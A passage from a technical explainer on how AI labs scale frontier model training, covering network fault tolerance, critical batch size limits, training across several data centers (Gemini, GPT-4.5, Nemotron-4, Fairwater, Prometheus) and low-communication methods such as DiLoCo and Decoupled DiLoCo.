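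Packets can also go missing when too many reach a switch at once, because an overloaded switch normally drops some of them. With MRC, the switch can instead remove a packet's contents and forward just the header, which prompts the receiver to request the contents again. The request also signals to the sender that the path was busy rather than broken.

OpenAI has also turned off the system that lets switches recalculate routes. The sender now chooses the whole path, and the switches follow fixed instructions. MRC can bypass a broken path within tens of microseconds, without waiting for the switches to recalculate the route.

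During the job on 75,000 GPUs, an upper-tier switch stopped forwarding data. About a quarter of the job's connections lost packets, roughly 580,000 in all. The job slowed briefly and recovered, and rebooting the switch later did not affect it. A fault in the link between a GPU and its first switch is more serious, because that GPU has at most eight such links. In the job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical part repeatedly interrupted four of these links, three of which the job was using. The whole job ran about 25% slower for a minute, then returned to full speed. OpenAI says losing even one such link used to stop a job.

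These reports come from the companies that built MRC. They had no large cluster on which to compare it with the older protocol, but they did compare the two on 64 GPUs. When the GPUs exchanged large messages in a ring, the older protocol generally reached only half the possible speed with one connection per transfer. MRC was faster, even when the older protocol used 16 connections.

MRC can't help when a GPU breaks, or when the optical part that carries all of a GPU's links fails. At Llama 3's rate of interruptions per GPU, the expected time between interruptions on 131,072 GPUs would be 23 minutes. Preventing every interruption caused by switches and cables would raise that to only 25 minutes. For GPU failures, a lab still needs something like Meta's method. OpenAI may already have such a method, since Araujo and colleagues mention that a failed server is easy to remove from a running job.

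### How much data one step can use

If the network is good enough and the run survives its failures, the lab could add more copies of the model, which makes the batch of data in each step larger. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so the run needs fewer steps. But beyond the *critical batch size*, the gradient is already accurate enough that adding more data to each step hardly improves it.

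Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018. If *B* is the critical batch size, a step with batch size *b* achieves this share of the most that any single step could:

**progress per step = 1 ÷ (1 + B/b)**

| Batch size | Progress per step | Steps needed, compared with the minimum | Data needed, compared with the minimum |
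|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the critical size | 20% | 5 times | 1.25 times |
| The critical size | 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| Four times the critical size | 80% | 1.25 times | 5 times |

A lab already at the critical batch size could quadruple both its chips and its batch. Each step would take about as long, and the run would finish 1.6 times faster, but it would use 2.5 times as much computation to produce the same model. This is mostly a waste for a lab with a fixed number of chips and a deadline.

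The critical size depends mainly on how much data the run uses. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a rule from earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data:

**critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × D^0.47**

The rule gives a batch of about 30 million tokens for a run on 10 trillion tokens, and about 87 million for a run on 100 trillion. Both figures are very rough, because the 2025 paper used the rule for runs of up to 152 billion tokens, and even a run on 10 trillion is far outside that range.

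*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that the critical size also rises during a run. Meta similarly increased Llama 3's batch from 4 million tokens to 8 million and then 16 million. At the end, each GPU had about 1,000 tokens per step. At that ratio, a run on 131,072 GPUs would need a batch of about 134 million tokens, well above either estimate.

A lab that wants to use that many GPUs must therefore divide each copy of the model among more of them. Larger models make this easier because they require more arithmetic per token. But splitting a copy among more GPUs also adds to the frequent communication within it.

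### Where more chips stop helping

As a lab spreads each copy of a model over more chips, each chip has less to compute between data exchanges, until moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that looks for the best way to divide a model among a given number of GPUs, and used it to find where data movement begins to slow training.

For three-month runs on H100s in eight-GPU servers, utilization begins to drop seriously, meaning below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain, at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That figure is for a model that uses all its weights for every token. For models that use only some of their weights at a time, as many do, it is 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

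Adding chips beyond this point still speeds up the run, but each one helps less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. Doubling the number of GPUs would then make the run about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast.

A much larger run would reach a hard limit because a model's layers have to run one after another, so a step can't be made arbitrarily short. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's example, a step goes forward and then backward through 100 blocks of layers, with two calculations per block each way, for a total of 400 calculations in a row. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, however many GPUs share the work, because starting a calculation and sending the result both take time. The shortest possible step is therefore 3.6 milliseconds.

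About 2.2 billion such steps fit into three months. With 4 million tokens per step, the run could process at most 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest sensible model would have around 430 trillion weights. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* calls this limit the "latency wall" and lists it with power, chip production and data as possible limits on growth. Today's runs are far below this limit. The steps in Meta's test took about 20 seconds each, over 5,000 times the minimum.

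Both estimates depend heavily on the batch size. The latency limit rises with the square of the batch size, so a batch of 16 million tokens, which Llama 3 used, would raise it sixteenfold, to about 3 × 10³² FLOP. The data movement limit assumes that the critical batch size grows only with the sixth root of a run's total computation. If it grows with about the cube root, as researchers at DeepSeek reported, the limit rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

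Newer evidence suggests a growth rate between the cautious assumption and DeepSeek's. Under the 20-token rule, a run's data grows with the square root of its computation, so Zhang and colleagues' exponent of 0.47 for data becomes about 0.235 for computation. A run 1,000 times larger would then have a critical batch size about 5 times larger, compared with 3 times under the cautious assumption and 10 times under DeepSeek's. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) supports the link to data, finding that the number of steps needed at a given batch size changes with the amount of data but hardly at all with model size.

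Hardware has also changed since the estimate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that connecting every H100 at NVLink speed would raise the limit for data movement to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Racks that connect 72 GPUs with NVLink provide part of that increase. On the other hand, the simulator assumes that GPUs never fail.

A 100-day run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take about 4 million H100e at 30% utilization, according to the formula for the size of a run. Colossus 2, the largest site, has less than 1.5 million, so data movement shouldn't prevent a lab from using any existing site for one run. Epoch AI expects some sites to pass 3 million H100e around the end of 2027. They would come close to the original estimate of the data-movement limit, but an estimate for the hardware they will contain would probably be well above their size.

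## Synchronous training across several data centers

If one run fills a lab's largest site, a bigger run has to use chips at other sites too. Synchronous training works over long distances as long as the sites can exchange their results at every step without leaving the chips idle for long.

### One gradient per site

Data parallelism is the easiest way to divide a run between sites, because copies of the model need to exchange gradients only once per step. Each site holds at least one complete copy and processes its own share of the batch. The sites then average their gradients and all apply the same update, as groups of chips do within one cluster.

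The sites can differ in size. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) gives the example of one campus with 100,000 GPUs and another with 75,000. The smaller campus gets about 75% as much data per step, so both finish at roughly the same time. Its gradient counts for less in the average. A site with slower chips could take part in the same way.

Tensor parallelism would be far too slow over such distances. Suppose a lab splits every layer of a 100-layer model between two sites, and a message takes 10 milliseconds to travel between them. A forward and backward pass takes at least 200 exchanges, so messages add at least two seconds of waiting for each portion of the batch. Pipeline parallelism needs far fewer exchanges, and Nvidia considers it suitable between data centers too.

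A large site holds many copies of the model, and sending each copy's gradient separately would multiply the traffic. Nvidia's software avoids this with a method called *hierarchical all-reduce*. The GPUs at each site first add up their gradients, leaving each GPU with the site's total for one slice of the model. Each GPU then combines its slice with the same slice from the other site. Finally, the GPUs at each site share the combined slices.

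The long-distance link therefore carries one gradient in each direction, however many copies of the model each site holds. A lab can add chips at both sites without a faster link between them, but it needs a faster link to train a larger model.

### Delay and transfer time

The exchange takes time for two reasons. One is distance. Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 km per second, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which gives a delay of 5 microseconds per kilometer:

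**delay in seconds = kilometers of fiber × 0.000005**

A signal needs 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 km, or 10 milliseconds there and back. Actual delays are longer because cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment along the way adds delay. Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between two data centers about 1,000 km apart. A round trip between the east and west coasts of the United States takes at least 43 milliseconds, according to Patel and colleagues. Even that is short compared with a training step that lasts several seconds.

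The other cost is the time it takes to send the gradient, which depends on its size and on the bandwidth of the link:

**transfer time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ bandwidth**

Five trillion weights is probably a realistic size for a frontier model today, since Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs used a model with several trillion. At 16 bits per weight, the gradient of a model that size is 80 terabits (Tb). Sending it in a quarter of a second takes 320 Tb/s of bandwidth. If the lab can spread the transfer over 5 seconds, 16 Tb/s is enough.

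One pair of optical fibers can carry about 51 Tb/s with 64 wavelengths of light at 800 Gb/s each. The faster exchange would need seven pairs, and the slower one about a third of a pair.

The next table shows how much a second site helps at different bandwidths. It assumes that one site takes 20 seconds to compute a step, about as long as the steps in Meta's test, and that two equal sites take 10 seconds for the same batch. It also assumes the worst case, that the chips are idle during the exchange.

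| Bandwidth between the sites | Time to send 80 Tb | Speed of two sites, compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s (a business internet connection) | 2.2 hours | 0.002 times |
| 8 Tb/s | 10 seconds | The same |
| 16 Tb/s | 5 seconds | 1.33 times |
| 51 Tb/s (one fiber pair) | 1.6 seconds | 1.73 times |
| 320 Tb/s | 0.25 seconds | 1.95 times |

Below 8 Tb/s, the lab would do better without the second site. Adding the 21-millisecond round trip that Nvidia measured would hardly change these figures, so bandwidth matters much more than distance for sites on the same continent.

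Connecting more than two sites doesn't add much traffic per link. If the sites form a ring, each passes on a running total of the gradients instead of each site's separate gradient, so each link still carries about one gradient in each direction.

By contrast, Shah and Blier (2026), in *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, call ordinary synchronous training over a wide-area network infeasible because the chips would spend too much time idle. They calculate that a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would need about 10 Tb/s to exchange an update every second. That is consistent with the formula above, so the disagreement is about how much bandwidth a lab can get. Shah and Blier assume long, low-capacity links, but a company that lays its own fiber can have far more bandwidth. They work for the DoubleZero Foundation, whose network they propose as part of the solution.

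Training runs are harder to spread across oceans than across land. Patel and colleagues say that undersea cables often have only 8 to 12 fiber pairs, whereas companies digging a trench on land may lay hundreds or thousands. The transatlantic cable MAREA has a total capacity of 200 Tb/s, and a run split across the Atlantic would need all of it for 0.4 seconds of every training step.

### Hiding the transfer behind computation

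The chips can keep computing during the exchange. The backward pass starts at the model's last layer and ends at its first, so the last layer's gradient is ready first. The software can send it while the chips are still working on earlier layers. Nvidia's software divides the exchange into chunks and sends each one while the chips do other work.

The transfer delays the next step only for as long as it continues after the computation has finished. If a site with a 16 Tb/s link could do all 5 seconds of sending during the backward pass, the two sites in the table would be almost twice as fast as one.

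That is a best case, because the first layer's gradient is ready only at the end, so some of the transfer always has to wait. Each copy of the model also usually processes its data in several portions, and no layer's gradient is complete until the last portion has gone back through it, which leaves less time for overlap than the length of the step suggests. A lab that wanted to lose very little time would probably build a link several times faster than 16 Tb/s. It could also let the chips start the next step before the average arrives, but the training would no longer be strictly synchronous.

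### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* applies this arithmetic to a much larger run. It describes a hypothetical network of 23 sites in the eastern United States, with 10 GW of power in total, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fiber. Each site is next to a gas power plant with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare. Many of these plants have spare capacity because they run mainly when demand peaks. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, generates about 2% of what it could in a year.

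Ten gigawatts would be enough for about 3.7 million GPUs, or roughly 9 million H100 equivalents, six times the capacity of Colossus 2. At 30% utilization, they could complete a 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP training run in 100 days. As a stress test, Epoch assumes all of this compute goes into pretraining one model with 72 trillion weights on 2,000 trillion tokens. In practice, a lab would probably spend much of it on reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which are easier to spread across data centers.

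| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch | 1.8 million |
| Time per step | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Longest acceptable exchange | 5% of a step | About 0.25 seconds |
| Delay around the ring | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds | 0.024 seconds |
| Size of the gradient | 72 trillion weights × 16 bits | 1,150 Tb |
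| Transfer time | 1,150 Tb ÷ 6,000 Tb/s | 0.19 seconds |
| Whole exchange | Delay plus transfer time | About 0.22 seconds |

Each link needs 6 petabits per second (Pb/s), 30 times the capacity of the MAREA undersea cable. The exchange would add less than five days to the 100-day run, even if none of it overlapped with computation.

The network would be cheap compared with the data centers it connects. Epoch estimates $290 million for the fiber, mostly for digging, and $120 million for switches, a total of $410 million. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks of GPUs $150 billion. Because digging costs much more than the fiber itself, a company can add bandwidth to a new route at little extra cost.

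Epoch's figure is probably too low, because it doesn't seem to include the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. If each carried 800 gigabits per second, the network would need 7,500 at each end of every link, or about 345,000 altogether. But even at $10,000 apiece, they would cost $3.5 billion, about 1.4% of what the buildings and racks cost.

The batch size is a bigger uncertainty. Epoch's 1.1 billion tokens is an extrapolation of the critical batch size, and the rule from Zhang and colleagues would give only about 360 million for this much data. Each step would then take 1.5 seconds, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds would slow the run by 14% instead of 5%, unless some of the exchange overlapped with computation. Doubling the bandwidth would cut the slowdown to about 8% and cost around $150 million more at Epoch's prices. So a smaller batch would make the network more expensive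 but wouldn't rule out the design.

The bandwidth needed also depends on the type of model. The model in this design uses only 4 trillion of its 72 trillion weights for each token, but the sites have to exchange gradients for all of them. A model with 4 trillion weights that used all of them for each token would take the same amount of arithmetic to train but need only an eighteenth of the bandwidth.

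### Google's Gemini runs

Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes training Gemini Ultra on TPUs in several data centers. The chips were grouped into SuperPods of 4,096. Google split the model between chips within each SuperPod and used data parallelism across SuperPods. Its network was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training, and its software scheduled data exchanges in advance to overlap with computation as much as possible.

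The run's *goodput*, the share of time spent on useful new steps, was 97%, compared with 85% before. Google attributes much of the increase to keeping extra copies of the model in the chips' memory, which allowed quick recovery from failures. High goodput means the run rarely stopped or repeated work, but it doesn't show how much the links between data centers slowed each step, since a slow step still counts as useful time.

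Google used the same approach for Gemini 2.5, with groups of 8,960 newer TPUs in multiple data centers. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. After a local failure, the remaining chips resumed within tens of seconds and ran at about 97% of normal speed while the failed group recovered. Previously, Google would have waited ten minutes or more for replacements. The chips were computing 93.4% of the time. About 4.5% of the steps were repeats or steps that engineers later undid, so the chips spent about 89% of the time on new steps that were kept.

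Neither report gives the number of chips or the distance between the data centers. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, has said that Google trained Gemini "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", according to Glenn Lockwood's notes on *multicluster training*. Epoch AI guesses that Gemini 2.5 was trained on 2 to 20 groups of TPUs in two to four nearby buildings, possibly all in New Albany, Ohio. Those TPUs would equal roughly 8,000 to 83,000 H100e, far less than the largest single sites have now.

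Google's data centers are close enough together to make synchronous training across them fairly easy. Patel and colleagues describe three sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, that are about 15 miles apart, with a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. A signal covers 50 miles in less than half a millisecond. They also report that in 2024 Google's software could already divide a synchronous run between campuses in the same region.

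### GPT-4.5 and Nemotron-4

OpenAI had to use more than one cluster for GPT-4.5 because the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster", its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said in a conversation quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. OpenAI changed how it managed the state of the run, and Tootoonchian suggested that the model was at the edge of what the old software could handle. He said the next tenfold increase would require fault tolerance.

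He didn't say how far apart the clusters were, and a single site can contain several. The one other hint comes from a paper on power use that Lockwood attributes to OpenAI, which mentions that the machines in a large job may fill most of a data center "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid". This suggests OpenAI has at least considered jobs that span data centers, probably within one region.

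Nvidia has published the clearest long-distance test. It first ran training for Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights, on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago. It then ran the training on the same number of GPUs split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart.

| | Chicago only | Chicago and Ashburn |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 3,072 | 1,536 at each site |
| Round trip between sites | None | 21 milliseconds |
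| Utilization | 51% | 49% |
| Training speed | 100% | Over 96% |

Nvidia kept the number of GPUs the same, so it could directly measure the loss caused by distance, which neither Google nor OpenAI has reported. The loss was less than 4%, which a lab would readily accept if adding a second site doubled its chips.

But the test was small. It used about 3% as many GPUs as Meta's 98,000-GPU test, and its gradient was about 5.4 Tb, a fifteenth of the size in the earlier example. Nvidia doesn't give the link's bandwidth, so we can't tell how much faster the link would have to be for a larger model. Nvidia also sells the equipment for such networks. Still, the result is consistent with the arithmetic. If a lab increased the link's bandwidth in proportion to model size and kept the steps the same length, the share of time lost should stay about the same.

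A larger run would also have more hardware failures, and a fault in the connection could stop both sites. A short speed test on 3,072 GPUs might not encounter either problem.

### What Microsoft's network allows

Microsoft built its AI Wide Area Network (AI WAN) to connect the Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, along with older AI clusters. It has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for the network, some of it new and some bought years ago for other purposes. At about 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber, the 700 miles between the two sites add at least 11 milliseconds per round trip.

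According to Lockwood's notes, Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2025 that the AI WAN supported up to 400 Tb/s. It isn't clear whether this is the bandwidth between two sites or the total for the network. If all of it were available between the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites, they could exchange the gradient of a 5-trillion-weight model in 0.2 seconds.

Microsoft also says Fairwater can support training models with hundreds of trillions of weights. At 400 Tb/s, the gradient of a model with 200 trillion weights would take 8 seconds to send. This could work if the steps were long and most of the exchange overlapped with computation, or if Microsoft has added bandwidth since.

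Microsoft described Fairwater as a network of sites that can support one job, but neither of its November 2025 announcements identified a run that had used the connection. Mark Russinovich, its chief technology officer for cloud computing, said of the need to train across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet", because others hadn't reached Microsoft's scale. His remark implies that Microsoft already needed such runs, but not that it had completed one.

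Microsoft says the network lets customers move different kinds of work, such as pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, between sites as needed. OpenAI could benefit from this without ever running a synchronous job across both states.

### Disclosures from 2026

*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained its Muse Wonder models on the first phase of Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio. Prometheus now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings connected by miles of fiber, including converted older data centers and quickly built temporary-style structures. Meta doesn't say how many of the GPUs it used at once to train Muse Wonder.

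Goodput was over 85% in pretraining and over 90% in reinforcement learning. Both figures are lower than the one Google reported for Gemini Ultra, though the companies may define goodput differently. Interruptions occurred about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, close to Llama 3's rate. On 100,000 GPUs, that would be one every 28 minutes. Meta has since improved the figure to 54,000 GPU-hours, and it plans to expand Prometheus to about a million GPUs working synchronously.

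Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a layer of switches that connects separate networks, with 16 to 48 Pb/s between each pair of regions. At 16 Pb/s, an 80 Tb gradient takes 5 milliseconds to send. That rate is more than twice what Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design needs, and about three times the 5 Pb/s that Patel and colleagues expected between campuses in one region. Meta doesn't say how far apart its regions are, so the paper shows that petabit links are no longer hypothetical, but not that anyone has built them over thousands of kilometers.

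GPUs still can't all use these links at full speed at once. The connection from each building's network to the shared layer is typically oversubscribed by about 4.5 to 1, so it can carry about 22% of the traffic that the building's GPUs could send together at full speed.

Long cables also need switches with more buffer memory. An overloaded switch signals the sender to pause, but data keeps arriving until the signal reaches the sender and the data already on the cable has drained. On a 100 km cable, this takes about a millisecond. At 800 gigabits per second, the switch has to store about 100 megabytes per connection, or it will lose data. Meta therefore uses switches with large buffers for the long links.

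Google's new Virgo Network, intended for even larger runs, can connect 134,000 TPUs in one data center, according to *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026). They write that training now needs more power and space than a single data center has, and that another Google network, Jupiter, connects sites for very large runs. Google Cloud says it can combine more than a million TPUs at several sites into one training cluster.

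In *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks*, Koley and Singh (2026) promise that training speed will increase nearly in proportion to the number of chips, up to a million. Like Microsoft's claims, this one comes from a company selling the capacity, and no completed run of that size supports it. Google's claim is more credible because the company has trained Gemini across data centers since 2023, but a million chips is many times Epoch's estimate for Gemini 2.5.

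### One campus or several

Epoch AI expects labs to prefer a single campus for as long as they can get enough power there. Links between sites can fail, and they complicate scheduling and checkpoints. Building a network across several states also requires permits from many authorities. A single campus is safer if training methods change, because any method that works across several sites will also work on one, while a future method might need more communication than long links can handle.

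Some actions by labs and their suppliers fit this view. Converge Digest reports that Meta once emptied five neighboring data centers, moving their existing work elsewhere, to make room for a cluster of 129,000 H100s. It also dug new trenches for fiber and designed robots to move the racks. Meta wouldn't have gone to this much trouble if distant sites were just as good.

Single sites have also become very large compared with past runs. Jaeho Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. A lab that is still deciding how to use all of one site has little reason to add another.

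Training across nearby buildings is normal, but no lab has publicly shown a frontier model being trained across distant regions. Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 were trained across multiple data centers, as Muse Wonder probably was, and so was GPT-4.5 if its clusters were in different buildings. The data centers in these known examples seem to have been on one campus or in one region. The networks seem able to support training a frontier model across distant regions, but the only documented long-distance test used 3,072 GPUs.

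OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters because no single one had enough compute, much as Epoch would predict. This suggests that labs might split a run when it outgrows any one cluster. Limited power could also lead them to split runs across sites. Epoch reports that new grid connections of 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, and it expects companies to choose a network of sites for anything above 10 GW. A lab that wants a much larger run sooner could join two existing sites instead of waiting for one big enough.

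When a lab rents its sites, the owners also have to connect them. Microsoft's AI WAN connects Microsoft's data centers, but the chips at Abilene belong to Oracle. OpenAI would need both companies' cooperation to train one model across Abilene and Fairwater. Combining sites from one supplier would be easier, especially if they have the same chips.

Anthropic may have such a group of sites. If it uses Amazon's two sites in Mississippi, they would add about 385,000 H100e of Trainium2 to the 818,000 at New Carlisle, roughly 1,000 km away. With the same 4% loss as in Nvidia's test, a run on all three sites would be about 1.4 times as fast as a run at New Carlisle alone. For a model with 5 trillion weights, Amazon would need to provide at least tens of terabits per second of bandwidth between Indiana and Mississippi, and Anthropic would have to move its other work off all three sites.

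## Training with looser links between sites

Sites with much slower links can still train one model together if they exchange results only rarely. A lab can also give distant sites work that needs little exchange, such as generating rollouts for reinforcement learning. Both methods let a run use chips that synchronous training can't.

### DiLoCo, step by step

The best-known way to exchange results rarely is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023) at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

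1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, *H*, often several hundred. The copies drift apart.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. This difference is its *outer gradient*, the accumulated change from the whole round.
4. The sites average their outer gradients.
5. Every site applies the same *outer update* to the starting weights, and the next round begins with identical copies.

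Suppose a weight starts a round at 1.00 and ends it at 0.90 at one site and 0.96 at the other. The outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. Subtracting 0.07 from 1.00 gives 0.93, the average of the two sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues found that this update worked poorly. DiLoCo instead uses momentum, which adds part of the earlier rounds' updates to the current one, so a weight moves further when successive rounds change it in the same direction.

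An outer gradient is as large as an ordinary gradient, but the sites send one only every *H* steps. Traffic therefore falls in proportion to *H*:

**average bandwidth = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ (H × seconds per step)**

The table applies this to the earlier example of a model with 5 trillion weights, with steps of 20 seconds at each site.

| Steps between exchanges | Bandwidth at 16 bits per weight | Bandwidth at 4 bits per weight |
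|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 Gb/s | 1,000 Gb/s |
| 24 | 167 Gb/s | 42 Gb/s |
| 100 | 40 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s |
| 500 | 8 Gb/s | 2 Gb/s |

A 10 Gb/s business internet connection is far too slow for synchronous training of this model, but it would be just about enough with 500 steps between exchanges. This assumes that the sites send data continuously, which they don't do in the original DiLoCo.

### What rare exchanges cost

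Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model with 150 million weights. After 24,000 steps of ordinary training, eight workers continued for another 64,000 steps and exchanged results every 500 steps. The table gives each method's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. The compute and time figures cover only the last 64,000 steps.

| Method | Compute | Time | Perplexity |
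|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism with eight times the batch | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with eight workers | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than ordinary data parallelism with a five-hundredth of the communication. The comparison probably overstates its advantage, because Douillard and colleagues tuned the settings for the outer update but left the other training settings unchanged, even for the run with the much larger batch. The same amount of computation gave the best results when one worker performed it all in sequence, but that took eight times as long.

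The model gets slightly worse with more training steps between exchanges. Perplexity was 2.9% higher with 1,000 steps than with 50, but traffic was 20 times lower. Exchanging more often than every 500 steps improved the model only slightly.

The number of workers matters more for very large runs. Going from one worker to eight lowered perplexity by 1.21. Going from eight to 64 used eight times as much compute but lowered perplexity by only another 0.06. Adding sites this way increases a run's FLOP in proportion to the chips but may hardly improve the model. Synchronous training has a similar problem beyond the critical batch size.

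Later research on larger models has mostly been encouraging. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) cites evidence that DiLoCo scales predictably with model size and can match data parallelism on the same compute budget, but finds that the copies combine less well when they are merged so rarely. Google DeepMind's newer experiments show the same predictable improvement as *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025).

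### Smaller and smoother exchanges

Basic DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but each exchange is as large as before, and the chips sit idle until it finishes. With 5 trillion weights and a 100 Gb/s link, they would train for 2.8 hours and then sit idle for 13 minutes. With a 10 Gb/s link, the idle time would be 2.2 hours.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a way to avoid most of this waiting. The method divides the weights into fragments and exchanges each one at a different point in the round, so the link carries a steady stream instead of occasional bursts. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later. A short delay hardly affects the model.

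Streaming DiLoCo also rounds each value in the outer gradient to 4 bits. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulates such rounding on a 1,000 km fiber link. A single wavelength of light could carry 158 billion 5-bit values per second, compared with 52 billion 16-bit ones. Sending the outer gradient of a model with 5 trillion weights would take about 32 seconds instead of 96.

Rounding errors can build up, though. In Reddy's simulation, 4-bit values reduced model quality by 1.8% after 40 rounds but by 86% after 640, because the central copy of the model drifted from the sites' copies. The reduction disappeared when the central copy applied the same rounded update as the sites. Most of these tests used a model with only 22,000 weights, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how many bits a frontier model needs.

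Another way to send less data is to keep only part of the model at each site. Many models contain groups of weights called *experts* and use only a few experts for each token. *FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave each site some of the experts and exchanged only the weights that sites had in common. If a token needed an expert from another site, the software skipped that expert. In tests, this cut traffic by a factor of up to 1.42 compared with other infrequent-exchange methods, and up to 45 compared with ordinary data parallelism, without hurting perplexity. Most of the saving therefore came from exchanging less often. The paper's figures for models with around 100 billion weights come from calculations rather than training runs.

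### When sites run at different speeds

In DiLoCo, every site still waits for the slowest one at the end of each round. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) measured this waiting in *GeoMesh*, using four different Nvidia GPUs in one region. They used software to limit the connections to 580–940 megabits per second, the speeds they had measured between distant Microsoft data centers. The fastest GPU, an H100, spent 21% of its time waiting for slower GPUs and 66% waiting for the network, so it did useful work only 13% of the time.

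Each site could instead exchange results whenever it is ready, but a slow site would then send an update calculated from old weights, after the others had already changed the shared model. In the same test, an asynchronous method reached a perplexity of 25.7 after 3 billion tokens, while DiLoCo reached 23.0.

Shin and colleagues kept the rounds synchronous but gave faster GPUs more steps and larger batches, so that all four finished at about the same time. They also sent only the sign of each value (whether the weight should go up or down) and an average size for each block of weights, which cut traffic by a factor of almost 32. This reduced the time needed to reach a given perplexity by up to 70%, though the model had only 150 million weights.

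*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies of the model remain slightly different after an exchange, which shortens the wait and makes the run less sensitive to broken connections. The resulting models were close to or about equal to DiLoCo's in quality.

### Google DeepMind's asynchronous version

Google DeepMind's newest design, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, removes almost all of the waiting. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a run divided among independent groups of chips, called *learners*, each with a complete copy of the model. A central program, the *syncer*, runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared weights. It collects the learners' copies of one fragment of the weights at a time, merges them, and sends back the result while the learners continue training.

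For each merge, the syncer needs only a minimum number of learners, which can be one. If there is time to spare, it waits briefly for more. Learners that have processed more data since the last merge count for more in the average. When a learner fails, the others keep training, and the failed learner later copies the current weights from one of them.

Google tested the brief wait with eight learners on two generations of TPUs. The slowest learner was naturally about 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added further random variation in speed.

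| What the syncer waits for | Useful training time | Average score on text tasks | Average score on image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| One learner | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| One learner, plus a brief wait for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Merging with whichever learner was ready kept the chips busy but produced a clearly worse model. Waiting briefly before merging restored the quality without leaving chips idle. This is promising for a lab with several generations of one manufacturer's chips, though the 18% gap is small compared with the almost fourfold difference between a GB200 and a Trainium2.

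In a larger test, Google trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens. Without failures, the model averaged 69.8 on text tasks with eight learners and 70.1 with ordinary training. When Google simulated the failures of a 1.2-million-chip cluster, the averages were 69.8 with eight learners and 69.7 with ordinary training. Useful training time was 88% with eight learners and 58% with ordinary training, even when ordinary training could continue on fewer chips.

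Those simulations assume that each chip fails once a year. Each GPU in the Llama 3 run caused an interruption about once every six years on average, so 1.2 million such GPUs would fail about as often as 200,000 of Google's simulated chips. In simulated clusters of 150,000 to 300,000 chips, useful time was 96–98% with eight learners and 80–88% with ordinary training. The gain is still worthwhile, but much smaller than the headline result.

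The design also suits chips that are available only part of the time. In one experiment, four learners ran throughout, and others joined during simulated quiet periods. With 12 extra learners, the run took 62% of its original time. Ordinary training with the same extra chips took 80%, because moving the model to new chips and exchanging gradients over longer distances offset much of the gain. One extra learner shortened the asynchronous run by 10% but made the ordinary one 7% slower. A lab whose customers are less active at night could train on the chips that normally serve them.

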